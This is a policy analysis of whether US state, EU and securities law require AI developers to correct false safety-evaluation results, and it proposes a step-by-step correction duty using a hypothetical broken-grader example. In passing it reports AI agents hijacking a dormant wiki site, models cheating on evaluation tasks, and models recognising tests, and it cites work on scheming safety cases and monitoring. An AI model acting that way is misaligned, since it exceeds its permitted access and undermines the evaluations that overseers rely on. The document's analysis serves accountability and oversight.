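New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced much of its text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version copies California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

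The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly penalizes failing to correct false information, but only in a filing that lists a large developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty does not cover a false hacking score, for example. At $1,000 a day, a company that leaves a false list of owners in the filing for 90 days could owe $90,000.

New York could add a broader duty without passing another law. The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, which could include a deadline for correcting test results. The Act itself doesn't protect whistleblowers, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

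Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law repeats the ban, the exception, New York's penalties and the daily fine for an uncorrected company filing. It also protects safety staff, but without California's rule on the burden of proof. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which no other state had required of these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

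The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published reports, and assess whether the company has substantially complied with the transparency section, which includes the ban on false statements. An auditor who finds the 70 percent result in the company's files would therefore have to consider whether the company has repeated the old score since. The auditor must describe material deviations and recommend improvements, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

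But the auditor doesn't have to rerun any tests, and the developer doesn't have to accept the recommendations. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

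All three state laws face some risk from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A court or Congress could override a state law, but an executive order can't repeal one.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

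The AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, they must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, as Freshfields notes. For the most powerful models, the documentation must include evaluation results. The article is worded as a duty to update, but it arguably requires correction too, because a file that still gives 56 percent after staff have found the real figure is hard to describe as up to date. Providers must give this documentation to regulators who ask for it and, to some extent, to companies that build on the model, but not to the public.

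The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories commit to keeping model documentation current and ensuring the quality and integrity of the information in it (AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

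The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most powerful models. Signatories send the European AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined, even if they aren't certain. The code's examples include developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, which would cover the faulty hacking test. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a duty to correct a safety case.

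The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds, listed in the European Commission's *Article 101*, include intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. This standard is not much stricter than that of the American state laws, which exempt an honest statement only if it was also reasonable.

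The Commission can ask a provider to take measures to comply with the Act and fine it for refusing, a ground listed in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the same article. It could therefore demand that a provider correct its documentation, whereas the American statutes let attorneys general seek only a penalty. The Commission has held these powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Breaching the voluntary code is not itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had also broken the Act.

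Giving misleading answers to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems carries a lower fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover (Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*).

| Law | Who can be fined | Must a company correct a safety claim that was honest when made? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Large frontier developers | No express duty | $1 million per violation |
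| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No express duty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | No express duty, but an auditor may expose the error | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Arguably, in documentation for regulators; signatories of the code also promise to revise their risk reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

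### How OpenAI reads its updating duty

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets these laws. The document serves as both its California framework and the public summary of its European one. In it, OpenAI promises to update the risk report for a model subject to the EU AI Act if the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", but makes no equivalent promise for models offered only in the United States.

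OpenAI gives three examples of what could trigger an update: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. In all three, something has happened since the original assessment. The examples don't include discovering that a test was wrong from the start, although the general wording is broad enough to cover it. OpenAI also promises to update "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", but sets no deadline.

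OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will not consider an update necessary if a model's abilities have not materially changed since the last one. The hacking model can still do 70 percent of the tasks, as it could on the day of its release, so a literal reader could conclude at the six-month check that no update is needed. The separate promise about an undermined basis should still apply, but an engineer arguing for a correction would have a stronger case under a rule that mentions errors.

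Because this is also OpenAI's California framework, California's attorney general could argue that breaking the European updating promise violates SB 53. OpenAI could reply that it made the promise only to meet European law. If the attorney general is right, OpenAI could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California for breaking a promise it made under a voluntary European code.

### If a laboratory lists its shares

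Securities law already imposes the express duty to correct that the state AI laws lack, at least in courts that accept the reasoning in *Stransky*. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are already listed, while OpenAI and Anthropic both appeared to be privately owned at the end of September 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that month that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and The Business Times had described it in August as heading for a public offering. Companies can submit draft listing documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially, so a listing may be well advanced before the public learns of it.

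Rule 10b-5 also covers private share sales, so a laboratory that misleads investors in a funding round can already be liable. Listing its shares would add stricter duties. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a materially false statement in the registration statement for its share offering, even if it believed the statement was true. If the registration statement included the 56 percent score and the score was material to investors, the developer could not use good faith as a defence, although it could under SB 53. After the offering, the company would have to file regular reports and could not repeat the score in them once it knew the score was false.

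A laboratory might instead write that it "believes" its model is safe. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A laboratory could therefore be liable if it says it believes a model is safe without mentioning that its main test is broken. Complete silence is safer for the laboratory, because the Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that an omission creates liability under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

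The SEC has already brought a case over a safety statement. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it had concluded internally that MCAS posed a safety problem and had begun to redesign it. The SEC found that Boeing had negligently violated section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers misleading statements in the sale of securities. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. A similar case against an AI developer would be harder if the error had little effect on the business. Investors would probably care that a flagship model had exceeded its own safety limit, because the company might have to withdraw it, but they might not care about an error in a test of a minor product, even if it put some users in danger.

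### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute gives it specific duties about the accuracy of its results, and the American bans on false statements don't apply to it because it isn't a frontier developer. But the Civil Service Code requires its civil servants to correct errors as soon as possible. If the Institute had supplied the 56 percent score, its civil servants would have a clearer duty to correct it than the developer that published it.

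The Code doesn't specify whom they must tell. The developer is the obvious first choice because its safety case relies on the result, and ministers should also be told if they have relied on it. Telling the public could be harder if the Institute had agreed to keep the test confidential. A breach of the Code can lead to discipline but gives outsiders no right to sue. A developer that lost money by relying on a carelessly produced result might sue for negligence, though the Institute has said since its founding that its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe. The proposed Hillsborough Law would add an expectation of candour.

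The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Department of Commerce. Its published evaluations are subject to the Information Quality Act, so a developer that disputes its model's score can petition for a correction. That procedure probably does not cover results that the Center shares only with the developer. The Center's staff must still disclose fraud, but no general rule requires them to report an honest error in a test.

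Private evaluators such as METR have mainly contractual and reputational reasons to correct their results. No AI statute required METR to correct its time horizon estimates in March 2026. If a developer keeps quoting a result that its evaluator has withdrawn, the ban on misleading statements applies to the developer.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that hid a false test result from its auditor would not break any law merely by violating the accord.

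Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could see a wrong score before the company publishes it, which auditors who visit once a year usually can't. Her contract will determine whether she may tell a regulator or the public. SB 53's staff protections would also not cover her, because she would be a contractor.

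Promises like these can still have legal effects. A company that claims to have embedded evaluators when it doesn't may be making a false statement about how it manages risk, which the state laws forbid. A company that writes the arrangement into its framework can be fined for not following it.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and endorsed two California bills on auditors and assessors. It also wanted developers to notify organisations promptly when a model breaks into their systems. The post does not propose requiring developers to correct false evaluation results. OpenAI is also designing a framework for reporting incidents of misaligned behaviour, but the framework would remain voluntary unless a legislature adopted it.

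### Complaints and enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of these AI laws by early December 2026. New York's Act had not yet taken effect, the Illinois audits had not begun, and the Commission had been able to fine model providers for only four months.

In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, and neither side claimed that a test result was false.

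In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and false claims about safety could count as deception, but it had not announced any charges.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that companies are complying, because most reports made under SB 53 are confidential. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. A corrected evaluation would appear in neither summary unless someone reported it as an incident or an employee complained about it.

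## What would a correction duty for AI safety cases require?

No AI law yet sets out, step by step, what must happen when a safety case turns out to rest on a false test result. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it solves fewer than 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network. An outside evaluator runs the test, the model solves 17, and the developer releases the model. One of the developer's engineers then discovers that the grading programs were broken on twelve tasks and had marked all twelve as failed.

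A correction duty would specify what the developer, the evaluator and the regulator must do next and by when. Most parts of such a duty already exist in nuclear, drug, securities and whistleblowing rules, but legislators wrote few of them for companies that can release a product without a licence.

### Tracing an error to the claims it affects

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Here the claim is that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The evidence is the score of 17, and the argument is that a model that fails most of these tasks would also fail at a real attack.

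A defeater may remove the support for a claim or show that the claim is false. When the engineer finds the broken graders, the claim loses its support, but the model may still be under the limit. If regrading then shows that the model solved 25 tasks, the claim that it solves fewer than 20 is false.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers search the whole argument for defeaters (reasons it might fail) and list them. The external reviewers also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind had neither estimated the risk left by the defeaters it named nor explained why that risk was acceptable. *Declare and Justify* (2024) had already argued that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One such assumption is that graders accept every correct answer, and writing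 it down gives someone a reason to test it.

Many published reports don't even state a limit. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. If the developer in the example had published 17 without the limit of 20, outsiders couldn't tell whether a change to 25 mattered.

The developer also needs a list of inputs that records the version of everything behind each result and the claims that depend on it. Part of the list might look like this:

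| Evidence | Versions | Claim it supports | Effect of the broken graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking test, 17 of 100 | Model build 7, tasks 2.0, grader 1.4 | The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack alone | Score is wrong or unsupported |
| Sabotage test, 6 of 50 | Model build 7, tasks 1.1, grader 1.4 | The model can't secretly damage the company's code | Same grader, so staff must check it |
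| Monitoring exercise, 45 of 50 attacks caught | Monitor 3.2, marked by people | Staff would notice an attack | None |

Without the list, staff would probably repair the hacking test and overlook the sabotage test. Lee and colleagues propose software that would keep such links up to date, revising the safety case after each round of design or testing. Government bodies or accredited reviewers would check the case with a separate tool, and a registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. They also note that many companies build products on another company's model, which can change without notice, so the version on the list may no longer be the one in use.

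Even a careful developer can lose track of where a number appears. Anthropic published corrected results for one of Claude Opus 4's coding tests in a later model's system card on 5 August 2025, but did not fix the original card until 2 September. Staff would have found both cards on a list of every document that cites the score.

Someone also has to keep using the list after release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired. They criticise existing AI safety cases for concentrating on release, when the developer argues that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Engineers call a document that merely confirms a decision "paper safety", and nobody has much reason to reopen such a document once the release is approved.

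### What starts the duty, and whose knowledge counts

The duty should start when someone finds a specific fault in an input, such as a grader that rejects correct answers. This follows the securities rule in *Stransky*, under which a company must correct a past statement that it later learns was false. Reasonable grounds to suspect a fault should also be enough, as they are under the EU's code of practice for risk reports. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by not investigating.

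Nearly every safety case also contains simplifications that its authors know are not strictly true, such as using 100 tasks to represent all real attacks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls these "felicitous falsehoods" and asks developers to show that they are true enough for the decision. A simplification shouldn't trigger the duty to correct if the developer disclosed it and explained why it was close enough. The broken graders should trigger it, because nobody had disclosed or allowed for them.

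The developer should count as knowing about a fault once anyone responsible for the test, the graders or the safety case knows, including a contractor. Similarly, an American prosecutor can count as knowing that testimony is false if a colleague knows. Fining a company over a fault that a contractor told nobody about would be harsh, so contracts should require contractors to report faults promptly. The regulator should fine the company only if it ignored a report or had no working way to receive one.

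A developer should also have to look for faults. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to validate AI graders against human experts. If comparing a few dozen answers would have exposed the broken graders, a developer that skipped the comparison should have known about them.

### When an error is material

On the day of the discovery, nobody knows how many of the twelve tasks the model solved. Its true score could be anywhere from 17 to 29, and if it solved three or more, the score is no longer under the limit. Because the error could change the conclusion, it is material immediately. If the duty began only when the exact score was known, the developer would have a reason to regrade slowly.

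Smaller errors need a running total, like the one in the nuclear 50°F rule, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. A fixed trigger can miss a small error when a score is already close to the limit. An AI rule could instead use five percentage points or the remaining margin, whichever is smaller:

report if |e₁| + |e₂| + … ≥ min(5, limit − score)

Each e is the change in the score from correcting one error, and "score" is the originally published figure. With a limit of 20 and a score of 17, the trigger is 3 points. Corrections of +2 and −1 would reach it, even though the new score would be 18. For a model that scored 4, the trigger would be 5 points. The 5 is arbitrary, and a regulator would have to adjust it with experience.

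Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its particular system. This formula lets the developer choose its own argument, test and limit. It only determines when the developer must report an error in the evidence it chose.

The effect of some faults can't be measured in points. For example, when Anthropic's scoring code had access to its models' reasoning during training, nobody could tell how much this had weakened the evidence. A general duty should cover any fault that a competent engineer would recognise as significant. The developer should also have to record why it considers a known fault insignificant.

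A disclosure dispute at OpenAI shows the value of such a record. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report, the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If staff had recorded at the time why they did not disclose it, an outsider could now check OpenAI's explanation against that record.

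### Deadlines and limits on use

US nuclear operators have two working days to report information they have identified as significant for safety, and 30 days to report a significant error in the cooling analysis. The nearest AI equivalent is voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, describes how the company would disclose cases of unintended model behaviour. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases, and it decides for itself which ones to publish. A broken grader would probably fall outside the framework, because the fault is in the test, not the model's behaviour.

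These periods would suit a correction duty reasonably well. The developer would report the fault within two working days, regrade saved answers within six, publish the corrected score within twelve, and revise the safety case within 30 days. Rebuilding a whole test could take longer, so the regulator could accept a schedule, as it does for reactors, provided the limits on the model's use stayed in place.

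Until it has the true score, the developer should make decisions as if the score were 29, the worst case. It should stop quoting 17 or using it to justify offering the model to new groups of users. Existing users could keep access if other safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, would be adequate for a model that scored 29.

These interim limits are modeled on FDA's power to stop reviewing a distrusted company's new drugs while leaving its existing ones on sale. When Japan's nuclear regulator froze the Hamaoka applications, it exempted work that directly reduced risk. An AI developer should likewise be free to install better filters or fix a security hole during the freeze.

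### Recomputing and checking the score

The easiest repair is to drop the twelve tasks:

17 / 88 = 19.3%

The model would still be under the limit. But this assumes that it did as well on the twelve as on the other 88, which would mean about two solved. When people read the saved answers, they find that it solved eight:

(17 + 8) / 100 = 25%

The twelve tasks may well differ from the rest, because a strict grader is most likely to fail on a task with several correct solutions, where a capable model may find one that the grader's author didn't expect. In a safety case that relies on low scores, the developer should regrade broken tasks instead of dropping them, and count any it can't regrade as solved. This rule gives the developer a reason to keep the model's answers, since without those twelve it would have to report 29 percent.

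The developer should also check the answers that the graders accepted, because correcting only wrongly failed tasks can only raise the score. But a developer that wanted a lower score could search the 17 passes until it found six that the model had obtained by cheating, which would bring the score from 25 back to 19. To prevent selective correction, the developer and an outside checker should agree on a method before the regrading begins and apply it to passes and failures alike. Even if they arrived at 19 honestly, the corrections would total 14 points (8 + 6), and the regulator would have good reason to distrust the test.

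Neither the developer nor the evaluator should have the final say, because the developer would like the answer to be two or fewer and the evaluator may want its graders to look less faulty than they were. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests assigning the checker at random and paying it from a central fund. The checker should mark the answers before seeing anyone else's marks. DeepMind's outside reviewers similarly recommended that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's.

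A complete external review would take too long. The review of DeepMind's case took four person-months for one round, and the reviewers left open whether a faster cycle was possible. With a good list of inputs, the checker could examine the hacking test, the other test marked by the same grader, and the claims that depend on them. The rest of the case could wait for its next full review.

### Publication and a protected channel

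A correction should show the old and new scores, the date, the reason and the claims affected. The EPA's table of air readings near schools, which puts original and revised values side by side, is a good model. Anthropic has kept a similar log for Claude Opus 4.6. On 17 February 2026, it lowered one score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent because a better detection system had found three more instances of cheating. Publishing such a small correction takes little effort and shows readers that the company is still checking, though it has almost no effect on anyone's decision.

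The developer should also tell business customers directly, as US reactor designers must tell the plants that use their designs. Customers may rely on the safety case for their own decisions. Barrett and colleagues tested their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. Such a company would need to know quickly if the evidence about the agent was wrong. Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases they could build on, so a duty to notify customers would have to come with a duty to supply the case.

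Anyone who worked on the evaluation should be able to report a fault, including contractors, whom California's AI law leaves unprotected. Protection should cover a reasonable report of a false input even if nobody has broken the law and the danger isn't catastrophic. An engineer who promptly reports her own honest mistake should have immunity from discipline, modeled on the immunity American pilots receive when they report to NASA. This immunity should not cover falsified results.

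The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommended a no-blame culture for similar reasons, with the organisation as author of the safety case. Employees would then have less reason to defend the document, since it would not carry their names. But a company could use collective authorship to avoid naming anyone who must act, so each important input should still have a named owner.

### The first thirty days

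The duty would require each party to do the following about the twelve broken graders. The periods start on the day the engineer confirms the fault.

| By | Developer | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | Reports the possible range of 17 to 29, warns customers, stops relying on the score | Withdraws the grader and warns every other developer that used it | Confirms the interim limits and assigns an independent checker |
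| 6 working days | Regrades the answers, finds 25 solved, and restricts the model's hacking abilities | Gives the checker the original answers and grader code | Receives the checker's result and decides whether the restrictions are enough |
| 12 working days | Publishes the change from 17 to 25 and the reason for it | Releases a repaired grader with a new version number | Asks other affected developers for their corrected scores |
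| 30 days | Submits a revised safety case | Reports how the fault got through and what else it checked | Accepts the case, rejects it, or sets a deadline for further work |

If the evaluator had found the fault first, it would have to tell the developer within the same two working days. It should not wait for that developer's permission to warn other developers, since their models may also have scored too low.

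At 25 percent, the developer can no longer argue that the model is under its limit. It could withdraw the model, or make a different argument, for example that filters and monitoring would stop an attack even by a model with this ability. The new argument would need its own evidence.

The developer might also propose raising the limit to 30 percent, arguing that 20 was too cautious. That could be true, but a limit chosen after the result is known, as the exponent was in the Mississippi lock study, is weak evidence of safety. The regulator should accept the new limit only if an independent expert would have supported it without knowing the new score.

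### How far the 2026 proposals go

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

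Several of its guidelines would make false inputs easier to find. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include checking training data by hand, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did, and preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels that would block further progress. In the example, tamper-proof storage would preserve the twelve answers. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

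According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A correction duty could use the same checkpoints by barring a model from the next stage until staff had dealt with every known error. Without a law, though, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it passes.

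Anthropic's November advice concerns the quality of the tests. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote, as Ryan reports. It advised developers to define what they want to measure before testing, report statistical uncertainty, and document test settings so that others can reproduce the results. It also warned that details as small as the order of multiple-choice answers can change the results. Following this advice would prevent some errors and help outsiders find others, but would not settle what a developer must do about an error in a safety case it has already used.

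The gap is partly a lack of common standards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI saying that no industry-wide framework tells developers how to disclose misaligned behaviour. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Those criteria could cover faulty evaluations, because a false score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model before any incident occurs.

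### Objections to the duty

The duty applies only to identified faults, so developers wouldn't have to correct a score whenever a second run gave a slightly different result. Scores do vary a lot by chance. A model that would solve 20 percent of such tasks in the long run has about a 27 percent chance of scoring 17 or lower on 100 of them. But the increase from 17 to 25 came from regrading the twelve saved answers without running the model again, so it can't be due to chance in the model's performance.

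The objection does reveal a weakness in the original safety case. To be 95 percent confident that the model's long-run success rate is under 20 percent, the developer needs a score of 13 or lower on 100 tasks. A score of 17 would have been weak support even with perfect graders. The safety case should specify whether its limit applies to the observed score or to the highest long-run rate plausibly consistent with that score.

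Developers also replace models quickly, sometimes before a 30-day correction would be finished. But they often reuse the same test on the next model, and a broken grader will produce another false score. One result can also cover several models under DeepMind's alert system. The outside reviewers point out that if a model stays below the alert level for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level for that capability. A developer that has completely withdrawn a model should only have to correct the record and check later models that used the same test.

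Some corrections could help attackers. Publishing the twelve tasks and the model's solutions might teach someone to break into a network, and future models could train on the answers. The public needs the corrected score and the general reason for the change, but not the solutions. The reviewers recommended that developers disclose the existence of confidential evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. Even the score alone could attract people looking for a capable hacking model. A regulator could let the developer delay publication for a few days while it restricts access to the model, but should set an end date so that the secrecy doesn't become permanent.

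A correction duty could penalize the developers that disclose the most, and this is hard to avoid. A developer that publishes its limit, test and graders gives critics far more to fault than one that publishes a paragraph of reassurance. DeepMind's reviewers worried that even their constructive criticism might discourage companies from sharing safety cases. People may also take the six cases published in OpenAI's misalignment reports as evidence that its models behave worse than those of a company that published none.

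The law can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to publish a minimum safety case and by penalising late or concealed corrections instead of honest errors. A prompt correction should also not count as an admission of negligence. None of this would stop a competitor or a newspaper from exploiting a disclosed error, so candour would still put a developer at some disadvantage.

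Finally, the public's reliance on safety cases is a good enough reason to require accurate information from AI developers, whether or not they hold a licence. Developers are not officials, and in most places they don't need a licence to release a model. A civil servant's duty to correct comes from public office, and a reactor operator accepts its duties in exchange for permission to run the plant. Neither reason applies directly to a private software company, but securities law makes private companies correct false statements because investors rely on them. The public relies on safety cases in much the same way.

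Current AI law provides a weaker basis for stopping a product's use than nuclear licensing does. A nuclear regulator can suspend a licence, but a regulator that does not license AI models needs a separate power to restrict them. The European Commission has some power to require compliance measures, while the American state AI laws provide mainly for penalties. Legislators in those states could fairly easily adopt the reporting, recomputation and publication parts of the duty. Limiting a model's use while its safety case is under correction would require a new power, or would depend on developers' promises and on customers refusing to use the model.
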